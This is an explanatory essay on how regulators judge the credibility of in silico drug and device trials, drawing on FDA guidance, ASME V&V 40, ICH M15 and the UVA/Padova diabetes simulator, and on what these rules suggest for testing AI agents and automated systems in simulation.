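# What the credibility rules for simulated drug and device trials can teach simulation-based testing of AI systems

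## What is an in silico trial, and how is it like a simulated test of an AI system?

An in silico trial tests a drug or medical device on computer models of patients, either in place of real patients or in addition to them. Regulators in the United States and Europe accept some of this evidence and have written procedures for judging it. AI developers also test their systems in simulation, for example by driving automated cars through virtual streets or having software assistants serve simulated customers, sometimes before a real trial and sometimes in place of one. Both groups need to know how much a good simulated result justifies trusting the real product, and medicine has fairly careful terms for discussing this.

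Researchers use "virtual trial", "in silico study" and "in silico trial" interchangeably, and no definition is generally accepted, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024), a paper led by a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), broadly defines an in silico trial as a computational study that evaluates a medical intervention on a cohort of computational patient models. This definition sets no minimum for the number of patients or the detail of the models.

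### Models and virtual patients

A *model* is a simplified description of a system, in equations or rules, that a computer can run. A *simulation* is a run of the model, in which the computer calculates what follows from a given set of starting conditions. For a metal implant, the model might consist of the implant's shape, the stiffness of the metal and the equations that relate load to stress. Calculating the stresses under a particular load is a simulation, and it helps predict whether the implant will crack.

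Some models are built from known causes, such as the laws of mechanics, while others are built from data, as when a machine-learning program fits a pattern to thousands of records without explaining why it holds. *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models* (Musuamba, Skottheim Rusten and colleagues, 2021) calls the first kind mechanistic and the second data-driven. Many real models combine the two. The difference matters for AI because the FDA's guidance for device makers does not cover purely data-driven models, according to the agency's webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024).

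A *virtual patient* is a patient model with all its parameters filled in. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a model of how the body handles sugar, with 13 differential equations and 26 parameters left open. Each set of 26 values defines one virtual patient, so 300 sets define a virtual cohort of 300. Researchers may take the values from measurements of one real person or draw them from a statistical distribution, in which case the patient is plausible but doesn't correspond to any real person. Balmus and colleagues reserve "digital twin" for a model that follows one real person over time, takes in new measurements and guides treatment. They know of no in silico trial that has used one.

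### Why anyone simulates

Researchers simulate trials partly to save money, since clinical trials are expensive and getting more so, and partly to save time. Medtronic's leadless pacemaker, for example, holds on to the heart wall with small metal hooks. The heartbeat flexes these hooks and can break one, perhaps after years. Studying fractures in patients would require a long follow-up, so the researchers ran 50 million simulations of hook and heart instead.

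Some questions cannot be studied in human trials. An MRI scanner can heat a metal implant enough to damage surrounding tissue, and researchers may not heat implants inside volunteers to find the safe limit. Simulation can also cover rare events. In one study of implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of dangerous rhythms, researchers generated 11,400 virtual hearts covering 19 kinds of rhythm disorder, more variety than most hospitals could recruit. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), teaching material from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), describes another use, which is studying accidents that engineers cannot stage.

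Simulation also permits experiments that would be impossible in a real trial. The same virtual patient can receive the treatment in one run and the control in another, with no other difference between the runs.

All of this applies to AI with little change. A car maker cannot test a self-driving car by arranging ten thousand near-collisions with real children. A software assistant with permission to alter company records can damage them during the test.

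### Checking the simulation

*Verification* means checking whether the software solves its equations or follows its rules correctly, which requires no real-world data. For the metal implant, an engineer can run the program on a textbook problem with a known answer, then divide the implant into finer and finer pieces and see whether the calculated stress stops changing. Pathmanathan and colleagues point out that in a cohort of virtual patients, a division fine enough for one may be too coarse for another, so checking only a "typical" patient can miss large errors for others.

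*Validation* means checking a model's output against real data, called the *comparator*. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hip implant. Engineers fix the implant's stem in a synthetic bone, load it on a bench, measure the strain with gauges and compare the model's output with the gauge readings, which are the comparator. Animal data, clinical data or statistics on a whole population can also serve as comparators, but according to the paper, there is no validation without one. The bench test uses one synthetic bone under controlled load, while the model is meant to represent many living people who walk, climb stairs and fall. *Applicability* is the extent to which validation under one set of conditions supports using the model under another.

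*Uncertainty quantification* estimates how far off the answer could be. If the stiffness of a patient's bone is known only within a range, the engineer runs the model across that range and reports a range of strains instead of a single figure. Viceconti and colleagues treat a model that matches the experiment but rests on very uncertain assumptions as suspect, because it may not match under different conditions. Adding detail does not by itself make a model more credible, since each new parameter must be measured or guessed.

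Verification and validation also have a second meaning in product engineering, where verification shows that a device meets its specifications and validation shows that it meets its users' needs. FDA guidance on devices that adjust treatment automatically uses the words this way. A manufacturer can verify and validate an insulin pump in the product sense without running any simulations. Much writing on AI safety also uses the product sense, so a claim that someone has "validated" an AI system in simulation may not mean that anyone validated the simulator.

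### The same ideas in AI testing

An *AI agent* is an AI system that works toward a goal over many steps and observes the result of each action before taking the next. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that books a flight by searching, comparing and paying. The *policy* is the part of the system that chooses the next action from what the system observes. An automatic insulin controller also has a policy, which chooses a dose based on readings from a glucose sensor. *Diabetes Technology* explains that the controller generally has only these readings, the record of insulin delivered, and whatever the wearer enters about meals and exercise, whereas a healthy pancreas also receives signals from nerves, hormones and nutrients other than glucose.

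A *simulated environment* is software that stands in for the place where the agent will work. It receives each action and returns the next observation. For the flight-booking agent, it might be a mock reservation system with invented flights and fares. A *simulated user* is a program, now often another language model, that plays the agent's user, for example by asking for a refund, giving a wrong date or acting impatient. A *world model*, usually trained on data, predicts how an environment will respond to an action. For example, one trained on driving video could generate the next camera images after a turn of the steering wheel.

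The glucose model does the same job as a world model, since it predicts how a body responds to a dose, but it is built from physiology. A learned world model is at the data-driven end of the range, which the FDA's guidance does not cover.

Medicine has less to offer on simulated users. The closest equivalent is the clinician model, such as the program that stood in for a radiologist in an FDA project comparing two kinds of breast X-ray. Pathmanathan and colleagues list validation tests that a simulated trial might include and give published examples for most of them, but they know of no example of testing a clinician model on independent data. Medical simulations also include little patient behavior. The drug studies that Balmus and colleagues survey leave out missed doses, dosing errors and the social setting in which people take medicine. Medical simulation has its best record with physics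 and physiology, but a customer-service agent's performance depends far more on what people do.

### Two arrangements

In the first arrangement, the product and the body are both models. *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights* reports one such trial. A flow diverter is a fine mesh tube that surgeons place in a brain artery to slow the blood entering an aneurysm, a weak bulge in the wall, so that the blood there clots and seals it. The researchers placed a virtual flow diverter in 164 virtual patients with 82 different artery shapes and calculated the blood flow. The predicted success rates matched those of three earlier clinical trials. Success meant that average flow speed inside the aneurysm fell by more than 35 per cent. This measure stands in for the outcome that matters to a patient, a sealed aneurysm. The trial therefore has at least three possible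 sources of error: the model of the tube, the model of the artery and the use of flow speed to predict sealing.

In the second arrangement, the real product runs against a simulated body. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists four parts of an insulin-dosing test: a virtual patient, a simulated sensor with realistic errors, the controller, and a simulated pump. The controller can be the same program that a patient would later use. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that ordinary software tests cannot replace this kind of test because they check pieces of code, while the danger comes from the feedback loop between the whole algorithm and the patient's metabolism. When the product is a physical device wired to a patient model, engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing.

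Tests of AI systems nearly always follow the second arrangement. The AI system is software, so the developer can run it directly and has little reason to build an approximation of it. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* belongs to both fields. It describes an insulin controller that uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, and reports a test of the controller on ten adult and ten child virtual patients. Most exceptions to this arrangement are partial. In a driving simulator, for example, the driving software may be real while the cameras, tyres and brakes are models. A copy of the product counts as the product only while it stays faithful to the original. In the defibrillator study, researchers programmed the detection algorithms of two devices into their simulation. If those versions had differed from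 the manufacturers' code, they would have been models that needed their own validation. The same doubt arises when an AI agent is tested with different instructions or tools from those it will have in use.

The simulated world is therefore the main thing that needs validating. For the flow diverter, researchers have to check the device model against bench tests, the artery model against patient data, and the two models together. For an AI agent, the first check is mostly unnecessary, but the others are harder because the agent's actions determine which conditions the simulator must reproduce. A controller that doses aggressively can drive a virtual patient to blood sugar levels at which nobody has compared the model with a real person, and the simulator will still return a number. A simulator validated with a cautious policy may thus be unreliable for testing an aggressive one.

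### Four outcomes of a simulated test

A simulated test passes or fails the *system under test*, the product whose safety is in question, and the result may or may not match what happens in reality. A true pass is a pass for a system that is safe, and a true fail is a fail for one that is unsafe. A false alarm is a fail in simulation for a system that would have been safe. A *false clearance* is a pass in simulation for a system that fails in reality.

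Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers put 1,000 insulin-dosing algorithms through a simulator, and that 100 of them would harm patients.

| | Safe in reality | Unsafe in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 855 (true pass) | 20 (false clearance) | 875 |
| Fails in simulation | 45 (false alarm) | 80 (true fail) | 125 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The simulator is right 935 times out of 1,000. A second simulator with 5 false alarms and 60 false clearances would be right just as often, but it would let through three times as many dangerous algorithms. A single accuracy figure doesn't show the number of false clearances, which matters most.

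This matters most because removing the physical test lets more unsafe algorithms reach patients. If a physical test follows the simulation and catches nine in ten of the unsafe algorithms that reach it, 2 of the 20 false clearances reach patients. If the simulation replaces the physical test, all 20 do. The 45 false alarms also harm developers, and patients who wait longer for a good device, but removing the physical test doesn't add to them.

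Statisticians have built this asymmetry into at least one method. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a scheme for combining a real trial of heart-device leads with a simulated one. The more closely the two sets of results agree, the more virtual patients count toward the conclusion, up to a preset limit. If the results disagree badly enough, only the real patients count. The comparison is deliberately lopsided because predicting too many broken leads is better than predicting too few.

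Repeated attempts make an unsafe algorithm more likely to pass. In the table, such an algorithm has a one-in-five chance of passing. If developers revise their algorithms after each failure without fixing the underlying fault, and each revision has an independent one-in-five chance, about two in three of these algorithms will have passed by the fifth attempt. This is a practical concern for AI systems because developers often revise, and even train, them in the same kind of simulator that is later used to test them.

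False clearances are also the hardest outcome to count, because a developer whose safe product fails has every reason to investigate and complain, but nobody investigates a pass. Without the physical test, the first sign of a false clearance may be an injury. The remedy is to keep physically testing some of the cleared systems. The sample has to be fairly large, because a random check of 50 of the 875 cleared algorithms would miss all 20 dangerous ones about 30% of the time.

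## How do regulators decide whether a simulation is credible enough?

In its November 2023 guidance for device makers, the FDA noted that companies often submitted simulation results without clearly explaining why the model could be trusted for the purpose at hand. The guidance recommends nine steps, starting with a question about the device and ending with a report on the model's credibility. It is not legally binding and contains no pass mark. The FDA expects each company to decide case by case how credible its model must be, probably in discussion with the agency's reviewers.

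Much of the reasoning comes from V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that ASME published in 2018. Engineers already had standards that explained how to check a model, but *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the ASME subcommittee that wrote V&V 40, describes the new standard's aim as working out how much checking a particular use of a model needs. The subcommittee decided that the checking should match the risk of relying on the model for that use.

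*Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, by the FDA's Pathmanathan (2024), explains that a company can follow the agency's guidance by following V&V 40. The agency mainly added a broader view of what counts as evidence. V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers will compare the model with new, well-controlled bench tests. That works for a metal part in a testing machine, but less well for a model of blood flow in one patient's heart or for a cohort of virtual patients.

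### The question and the model's part in answering it

In step 1, the company states the *question of interest*, the decision or concern the simulation will help settle. The FDA's example is whether an implant will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial loading its designers anticipate. For a stent, the mesh tube that holds an artery open, radial loading is the squeeze of the artery wall.

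The question has to be about the real world. "Does the model predict stress to within 10%?" would not qualify, because it is about the model. The question should also be narrow, and the FDA gives "Is the device safe?" as an example that is too broad. A stent that never fractures can still cause a clot, which a stress calculation doesn't address. "Is this AI agent safe?" is too broad for the same reason. "Will this assistant issue a refund to a customer who has failed the identity check?" is closer to the kind of question the FDA wants.

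In step 2, the company describes the *context of use*: what it will model, the main inputs and outputs, how the outputs will help answer the question, and what other evidence it will use. For the implant, engineers might combine calculated stresses with fatigue tests on real samples to estimate a safety factor, the margin between the load the implant will carry and the load that would break it. If they dropped the fatigue tests and relied on the calculation alone, the context of use would change even though the software stayed the same, and they would have to assess the model's credibility again.

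### Model risk

In step 3, the company rates *model risk*, the possibility that relying on the model leads to a wrong decision and then to harm. The rating has two parts.

*Model influence* is the weight of the simulation compared with the other evidence. It is high if the simulation is the only evidence, and may be low if animal tests will also help answer the question. Similarly, when simulation software is part of a device, a program that gives a doctor one more piece of information has less influence than one that alone determines the treatment.

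*Decision consequence* is the harm that a wrong answer to the question would cause. It ranges from minor inconvenience for the patient to serious injury or death. The FDA recommends that companies consider how severe and how probable the harm would be.

Companies then combine the two ratings on a grid. The one below is an illustration that uses five levels of risk.

| | Minor consequence | Moderate consequence | Severe consequence |
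|---|---|---|---|
| **Low influence** | Low | Low to medium | Medium |
| **Medium influence** | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| **High influence** | Medium | Medium to high | High |

An excellent model and a poor one receive the same risk rating if they do the same job, because the rating does not measure how likely the model is to be wrong. When an engineer asked about this at the FDA's webinar, Pathmanathan replied that decision consequence has nothing to do with the model. This makes sense because the rating determines how thoroughly the company must test the model. If the rating depended on the model's quality, a company could use its confidence in the model as a reason to test it less.

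A company usually can't change the consequence of a fractured stent, but it can reduce the model's influence by running more physical tests. Under the procedure in the ASME slides, a company that can't carry out the validation its model needs may have to redefine the context of use, which changes the risk and therefore the amount of validation required. For example, the company could use the model to pick the worst-case stent size and then test that size on a bench.

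Replacing a physical test with a simulation removes the other evidence and raises the simulation's influence on the decision toward the highest level. The framework then requires more validation, because no physical test remains to catch a false clearance.

### The evidence, and how much of it

Step 4 is choosing the evidence. The FDA lists eight categories.

| Category | What the company shows |
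|---|---|
| 1. Code verification | The software implements the equations correctly and has no detectable bugs |
| 2. Model calibration | The model fits experimental or clinical data after engineers tune its parameters |
| 3. Bench test validation | The model's output agrees with independent laboratory measurements |
| 4. In vivo validation | The output agrees with independent measurements from animals or patients |
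| 5. Population-based validation | A set of virtual patients agrees with data on a real population |
| 6. Emergent model behavior | The model reproduces known effects that nobody explicitly built into it |
| 7. Model plausibility | The equations, assumptions and inputs are reasonable |
| 8. Calculation verification and uncertainty in the context of use | The numerical error and uncertainty are known for the conditions that matter to the decision |

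The categories differ in strength, although the FDA does not present the list as ranked or complete. A model with many adjustable parameters can fit the data its builders tuned it on and still predict badly, so the agency usually treats calibration as a complement to validation. In its summary of the guidance, the regulatory consultancy RegDesk describes emergent behavior as weaker evidence than validation.

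Population-based validation can miss errors that cancel out, because the company compares the virtual patients with the real population as a group and does not check each one against a real person. If a model overstates blood flow in small arteries and understates it in large ones, its average could be right while its results for nearly every patient are wrong. Comparing the full spread of results as well as the average would catch some of these errors, but not all.

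The FDA recommends that every submission include code verification, an estimate of numerical error, and either validation or other evidence that the model can reproduce real-world behavior. It does not prescribe categories of evidence for any particular submission.

In step 5, the company breaks each piece of evidence into *credibility factors*, the separate qualities that make it convincing. For a bench test, one factor is the number of samples. The company then writes a *gradation*, a list of options for that factor ordered from least to most rigorous. The V&V 40 gradation for test samples has three levels: a single sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and a statistically relevant number. A medium-risk model would normally need the middle level.

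If the risk falls between two levels, the default is the higher one, but Pathmanathan told the webinar that a company may try to justify any level. Another FDA panelist added that some factors will be above the target and others below it. For example, a company might test only three stents because each is costly to make, and compensate by measuring each one very precisely.

### One blood pump, two uses

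V&V 40 uses the example of a centrifugal blood pump, which moves blood with a spinning rotor, to show how risk changes the demands on a single model. The fast flow around the rotor can tear red blood cells apart (hemolysis). Engineers can predict this damage by simulating the flow and calculating the forces on the cells.

The pump is intended either to take over circulation during heart surgery, typically for a few hours, or to serve as a ventricular assist device, which supports a failing heart for longer. In both cases, the question is whether the pump damages too much blood. A wrong answer is more dangerous for patients with the assist device, because damage accumulates over a longer time and they depend on the pump after leaving the operating room. If the simulation has the same weight in both decisions, model risk is higher for the assist device.

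The table shows how this could affect the validation. The gradations come from the V&V 40 subcommittee and the FDA, but the levels chosen are an example.

| Credibility factor | Pump for surgery | Pump as assist device |
|---|---|---|
| Test samples | Several pumps, too few for statistics | A statistically relevant number of pumps |
| Sensitivity to inputs | Engineers vary the inputs they expect to matter most | Engineers vary every input across its full expected range |
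| Comparison with the experiment | Engineers calculate the difference between each prediction and measurement | Engineers also include the uncertainty in both the model and the experiment |

Suppose the engineers test three pumps on a bench and find that the predicted damage is close to the measured damage in each. This might be enough for the surgical pump. For the assist device, the same equations, software and bench data don't establish whether the prediction would be close for a fourth pump, or whether the measurements were precise enough for the agreement to mean much.

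Calling a simulator "validated" therefore means little unless the use is specified. A driving simulator may be good enough for choosing which situations to stage on a test track. If the developer then wants to use it to justify skipping the track and putting the car on the road, its earlier validation may be too weak.

### Is it enough?

Steps 6 to 9 deal with whether the evidence is adequate. In step 6, before doing the work, the company explains why the planned evidence would be sufficient if the results come out as expected. The FDA recommends sending it this plan in a *Q-Submission*, a formal request for feedback. The plan includes the question, the context of use, the risk rating and the planned tests, so reviewers can object to any of them before the company spends money on validation. The company carries out the plan in step 7.

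In step 8, the manufacturer asks the adequacy question again, this time with the results. It considers whether it tested all of the relevant features of the model, whether it met its goals, and how the predictions compare with the safety threshold. As an invented example, suppose an implant fails above a stress of 500 units and the model's predictions are uncertain by 50 units either way. If the model predicts 300, the true stress should be well below the threshold, but if it predicts 480, the true stress could be above it. The acceptable error depends on how close the prediction is to the threshold, which helps explain why the FDA sets no general accuracy requirement.

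Missing a goal does not automatically disqualify the model, since the company can argue that the results are still adequate. In the slides, Pathmanathan calls the final judgment a "subjective decision" based on all of the evidence and on engineering and clinical judgment. Step 9 is a report on the model's credibility, including its limitations, separate from the report on the simulation results.

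At the webinar, someone asked whether a company could win approval for a device in class III, the highest-risk class, with simulation alone. An FDA reviewer said this was possible in theory but hard in practice, because influence would be at its maximum and consequence would be at or near its maximum. He thought it would be easier to combine real and simulated patients, as in the scheme for heart-device leads described earlier.

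The two-part risk rating also works less well for in silico trials, because a trial addresses several outcomes at once, while a bench simulation usually addresses one kind of failure. For example, a simulated stent trial could supply all the evidence on fracture, half the evidence on blood flow and none on infection. A single influence rating would hide these differences. A 2023 extension of the framework to in silico trials rates risk by scope, coverage and severity.

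### The international guideline for drugs

Drug regulators now have a similar procedure. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical guidelines, adopted its guideline M15 on 29 January 2026. The guideline, *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), covers modeling and simulation that companies use to inform decisions about a drug, such as the choice of dose. The European Medicines Agency's version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), came into effect in the European Union on 23 July 2026. In the United States, FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) announced the final guidance, which is not binding, on 3 June 2026.

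ICH adapted parts of V&V 40, so most of the vocabulary is the same. Companies state a question of interest and a context of use. They then rate model influence and the "consequence of wrong decision" as low, medium or high, and combine the two ratings into model risk. When the two differ, the more influential one may determine the result, and the company has to justify every rating.

M15 adds *model impact*, which is how far the company's approach departs from what regulators would normally expect. Replacing a standard clinical study with a simulation has high impact, even if an error would do little harm. Risk determines how rigorously the company must evaluate the model, while impact helps the company and the regulator plan their discussions.

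The company records all of this in an *assessment table*, which it fills in at two stages. At the planning stage, it enters the question, the context of use, the ratings, the *technical criteria* that the model and its results must meet, and an explanation of why the approach suits the question. When it submits the evidence, it adds a summary of how the model performed and its conclusion on whether the results count as evidence. A company with several questions should use a separate table for each.

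ICH also recommends a *model analysis plan*, in which the company records its data, methods and criteria before it accesses the data or runs the analysis, whichever suits the case. The company can still change its methods, but it has to document and justify the changes. Without such a plan, it could look at the results first and then choose criteria that its model passes. ICH expects the company to make the data and code behind its evidence available to regulators so they can check the analysis.

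### A worked drug example

ICH's *Example of Assessment Table* (2026), a completed table published in July as training material, concerns an invented drug for a chronic disease. Patients receive it by infusion every four weeks at 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The company also wants to offer a fixed dose, which would be more practical and could prevent errors in calculating doses. Regulators would typically expect a clinical study, but the company proposes to use a model instead.

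The model is a *population pharmacokinetic* model, which describes how drug levels in the blood rise and fall and how this varies between people. The company built it from the drug's earlier trials, in which body weight was the only patient characteristic that made a significant difference. The company now uses the model to simulate the fixed dose in patients across the expected range of weights. It looks at total exposure to the drug over time, which is most closely linked to whether the treatment works, and at the peak level, which is linked to mild reactions such as fever and chills.

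The trials had already established which levels were acceptable. About 70% of patients reached the target range for total exposure at 1 milligram per kilogram, compared with 95% at 2 milligrams and all patients at 4 milligrams. Doubling the dose to 8 milligrams raised the share of patients with infusion reactions from 5% to 10%, but nobody had a serious adverse event.

The company rates model influence as medium, because the simulation and the earlier trials both contribute substantially to the answer. It rates the consequence of a wrong decision as low for efficacy, because even half the usual exposure would leave 95% of patients in the target range. For safety, it rates the consequence as medium, because few trial patients had very high exposures and a rare serious effect could have gone unnoticed. The overall consequence is therefore medium, and so is model risk. Model impact is high,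 because the company proposes to skip the expected study.

The technical criteria focus on the lightest and heaviest patients, because the switch to a fixed dose matters most for them. Suppose the fixed dose were 280 milligrams, the standard dose for a 70-kilogram patient. A 50-kilogram patient would receive 5.6 milligrams per kilogram, and a 120-kilogram patient would receive about 2.3. The company therefore requires that total exposure not fall too far below the target range, especially in heavy patients, and that the peak drug level not rise too far above its range, especially in light ones.

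ICH uses placeholders instead of numerical limits. The lower end of simulated exposure, for instance, may be at most "Y%" below the target, and the upper end of the peak level at most "K%" above it. ICH explains that real numbers might set a precedent for other drugs, and that a company should choose stricter limits when model risk is higher. The model in the example meets all of its criteria, but if it had missed one, the company could still have argued that the model was good enough.

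Simulation suits this case because the model only has to fill gaps between observations. The 280-milligram dose gives both patients an amount per kilogram that lies between doses real people took in the trials, and the trial data cover the full range of body weights. Few tests of an AI agent have such a complete record of how the agent behaves in the real setting.

### Who sets the thresholds?

Under both procedures, the company writes the question, rates the risk, chooses the levels of rigor and argues that the result is adequate, and it profits if the answer is yes. The main criticism of V&V 40 is that the company sets its own thresholds. Under the FDA's guidance, it can even write its own gradations of rigor, so its top level could be one that a stricter engineer would put in the middle.

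NASA's standard for models and simulations prescribes the levels for a core list of credibility factors, including the quality of the input data, the model's record of past use and the qualifications of the people who run it. A given validation level should therefore mean roughly the same thing from one team to another, whereas companies following V&V 40 may have used different scales.

Defenders of V&V 40 can reply that no fixed set of levels would suit every device. The FDA wants the same guidance to cover stents, heating from MRI scanners and software that simulates a patient's heart. A requirement to test 30 samples might be easy for a screw maker but unreasonable for a maker of artificial hearts, and it would be meaningless for a model that engineers can check only against clinical records. The V&V 40 subcommittee seems to have considered a more uniform scheme. Its slides include a 2012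 draft with a single five-level scale, from "unsophisticated" work for low-risk uses to "sophisticated" work for high-risk ones. Later drafts rated each factor separately.

NASA's levels are also less precise than they may sound. *Adapting Modeling and Simulation Credibility Standards to Computational Systems Biology* (2023) says the NASA, FDA and EMA standards are mostly qualitative because they cover a broad range of models, and suggests that standards for a narrower field can be more specific. Pathmanathan similarly concedes that particular fields and devices will need prescriptive standards in the future.

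The better defense of V&V 40 is that FDA reviewers can overrule the company by rejecting its risk rating, asking for more samples or refusing the application. *Commenters seek improvements in FDA's computational modeling draft guidance* (Craven, 2022) reports that people who commented on the draft generally praised the risk-based approach but suggested improvements.

This defense depends on having a reviewer with expertise, access to the evidence and the power to say no. If an AI developer used V&V 40 to assess its own simulated tests without such a reviewer, nobody would check how it used the framework's flexibility. Fixed levels, or thresholds set by an outside body, would matter more in that case than they do for medical devices.

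### Machine-learning models

The FDA's device guidance excludes standalone machine-learning models, so it would not cover a learned world model or a language model that plays a customer. Some models combine physics with machine learning, for example by using a neural network to estimate one quantity in a set of physical equations. For these, the FDA recommends separating the two parts as far as possible, applying the guidance to the physics and using other FDA resources for the machine learning. FDA scientists said in the webinar that they hoped to offer more specific guidance on such hybrids.

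M15 has no such exclusion. ICH lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among the methods M15 covers, and says companies should consider the problem of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. However, the guideline is very general and has no separate procedure for these models.

In January 2025, the FDA also issued separate draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, for companies that use AI to generate information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. These uses include predicting how a drug moves through the body, processing reports of side effects and choosing manufacturing conditions. The draft does not cover AI that searches for new drugs, or AI that helps with office work and has no effect on patients or study results.

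The draft has seven steps. In the first three, the company defines the question of interest, defines the context of use and assesses model risk. The FDA took these steps from V&V 40, even though ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models. In the last four, the company plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures, and decides whether the model is adequate.

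Machine learning makes the most difference to the plan. Engineers can justify the equations in a physics-based model separately from the data. A machine-learning model gets its behavior from the data, so the company has to describe the training data and the training process as well as the evaluation. The FDA warns that datasets vary in quality, size and how well they represent the relevant patients, which can bias the results. It also discusses maintaining credibility over time, because a model that was adequate when the company assessed it may not stay adequate.

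In this draft, the AI model is a source of evidence and the drug is the product under test. AI software that is part of a medical device falls under other FDA guidance. The same distinction applies when a robot is tested in a learned world model, where both the simulator and the system under test are AI. The steps in the draft could help assess the world model, but a credible world model would not by itself show that the robot is safe, just as an accurate flow model does not by itself show that a blood pump is safe.

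## When has simulated evidence replaced physical tests of drugs and devices?

Simulated evidence has replaced animal tests of insulin-dosing algorithms, some drug studies in volunteers, and part of a human trial of heart leads. It did not replace all human testing of a new product in any of the cases below. Two of the best-known examples replaced no tests, because researchers were testing whether a simulation could reproduce completed trials.

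| Case | Physical test at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes simulator | Animal tests of insulin-dosing algorithms | Simulation replaced them from 2008 |
| Heart leads | Part of a human trial | Virtual patients supplemented real ones, 2018 |
| Drug interactions | Some studies in volunteers | Simulation replaced them for particular drug combinations |
| Breast imaging (VICTRE) | Human trial comparing two kinds of X-ray | Simulation reproduced the main result |
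| Flow diverters | Human trials of a brain implant | Simulation reproduced the success rates |
| Ventilator weaning | Animal tests of automated ventilators | Researchers have proposed a model, 2026 |

### Virtual patients instead of dogs

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it by injection or pump. An artificial pancreas uses an algorithm to set the pump's doses based on readings from a glucose sensor. When the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation started its artificial pancreas project in 2006, the FDA required developers to test their algorithms on dogs before trying them on people, according to *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Models*, a seminar on V&V 40 (Aldieri and Curreli, 2023).

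In January 2008, the FDA accepted a simulator from researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova as a substitute for the animal tests. That April, it gave the group permission to try a new dosing algorithm on people. The group had supported its request entirely with simulated tests (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*).

The UVA/Padova simulator has 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. In the 2008 version, their insulin needs ranged from about 18 to 142 units a day. The group argued that such a varied cohort would show differences between patients better than a small animal study could, and would let developers test an algorithm closer to its limits. Simulation was also much faster. *Diabetes Technology* puts the computing time for 24 hours of automatic control at under two seconds, so simulating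 a day for all 300 patients would take under ten minutes.

A real glucose sensor tends to stay wrong in the same direction for a while, so an algorithm cannot remove the error by averaging a few readings. The group built this pattern into its simulated sensor and compared the simulated errors with data from 56 sensors implanted in 28 patients. Errors larger than 30 milligrams of glucose per deciliter (mg/dl) made up 2.3% of the real errors and 2.8% of the simulated ones.

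The group also used the simulator for a test that nobody would run on a patient, in which a pump jams at full speed and empties its entire reservoir, 300 units of insulin at 150 units an hour. The blood sugar of a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin fell from 110 mg/dl to 70, a common threshold for low blood sugar, in 37.5 minutes. The same drop took more than two hours in a virtual patient who was very insensitive to insulin. Designers can use results like these to work out how quickly an alarm has to sound.

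The group validated the virtual patients against three sets of human data. It checked that a unit of insulin had the same spread of effects in the virtual cohort as in real children and adults. It then reproduced glucose records from children in clinical trials and from adults in whom researchers had deliberately induced moderately low blood sugar. The simulator also reproduced a known fault in one type of controller, which had given real patients too much insulin after meals and caused low blood sugar a few hours later.

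Kovatchev and colleagues described simulation as a prerequisite for clinical trials, not a substitute for them. They warned against saying that the FDA had "approved" the simulator, since the agency had accepted it only for certain preclinical tests. Human trials were still needed to test whether the algorithms worked. In one early clinical study, automatic control reduced overnight episodes of low blood sugar from 23 to 5 and raised the share of the night patients spent in the target range from 64% to 78%.

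Other developers soon adopted the simulator. By 2014, 32 academic research groups had used it and published results in 63 papers, according to Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*. The FDA accepts it for products including new forms of insulin and glucose sensors, according to *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec*. However, the device maker Medtronic used its own diabetes simulator alongside animal testing rather than in place of it, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*.

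### What the diabetes simulator got wrong

*The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces* (Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues, 2014) reported that patients under automatic control in later human trials had low blood sugar much more often than the virtual patients did. This error was serious because severe low blood sugar can cause seizures and unconsciousness, and an algorithm that gave slightly too much insulin could look safe in the simulator and be wrongly cleared.

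The likely cause was the equation for how fast the body's tissues use glucose under the influence of insulin. In the 2008 version, it has this form:

*U* = (*V*₀ + *V*₁*X*) × *G* / (*K* + *G*)

Here *U* is the rate of glucose use, *G* is the amount of glucose in the tissues, *X* is the action of insulin, and the other terms are constants for each patient. When *G* falls, *U* falls too, so a drop in blood sugar tends to slow. In real patients, insulin's effect becomes stronger once blood sugar is low, which counteracts this slowing.

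In the 2013 version, Dalla Man and colleagues added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. They also multiplied the insulin term, *V*₁*X*, by (1 + *r* × *risk*). The *risk* term is zero while blood sugar is at or above the patient's usual level, grows as blood sugar drops below that level, and stops growing at 60 mg/dl.

The missing effect had been described years before the FDA accepted a model that left it out. Dalla Man and colleagues cite two descriptions, from 1999 and 2000, and Kovatchev, one of the simulator's builders, was the first author of both. The 2008 validation had even included patients with low blood sugar. Perhaps the simulator could reproduce a single episode that researchers had induced, but not how often episodes would happen with an algorithm in control.

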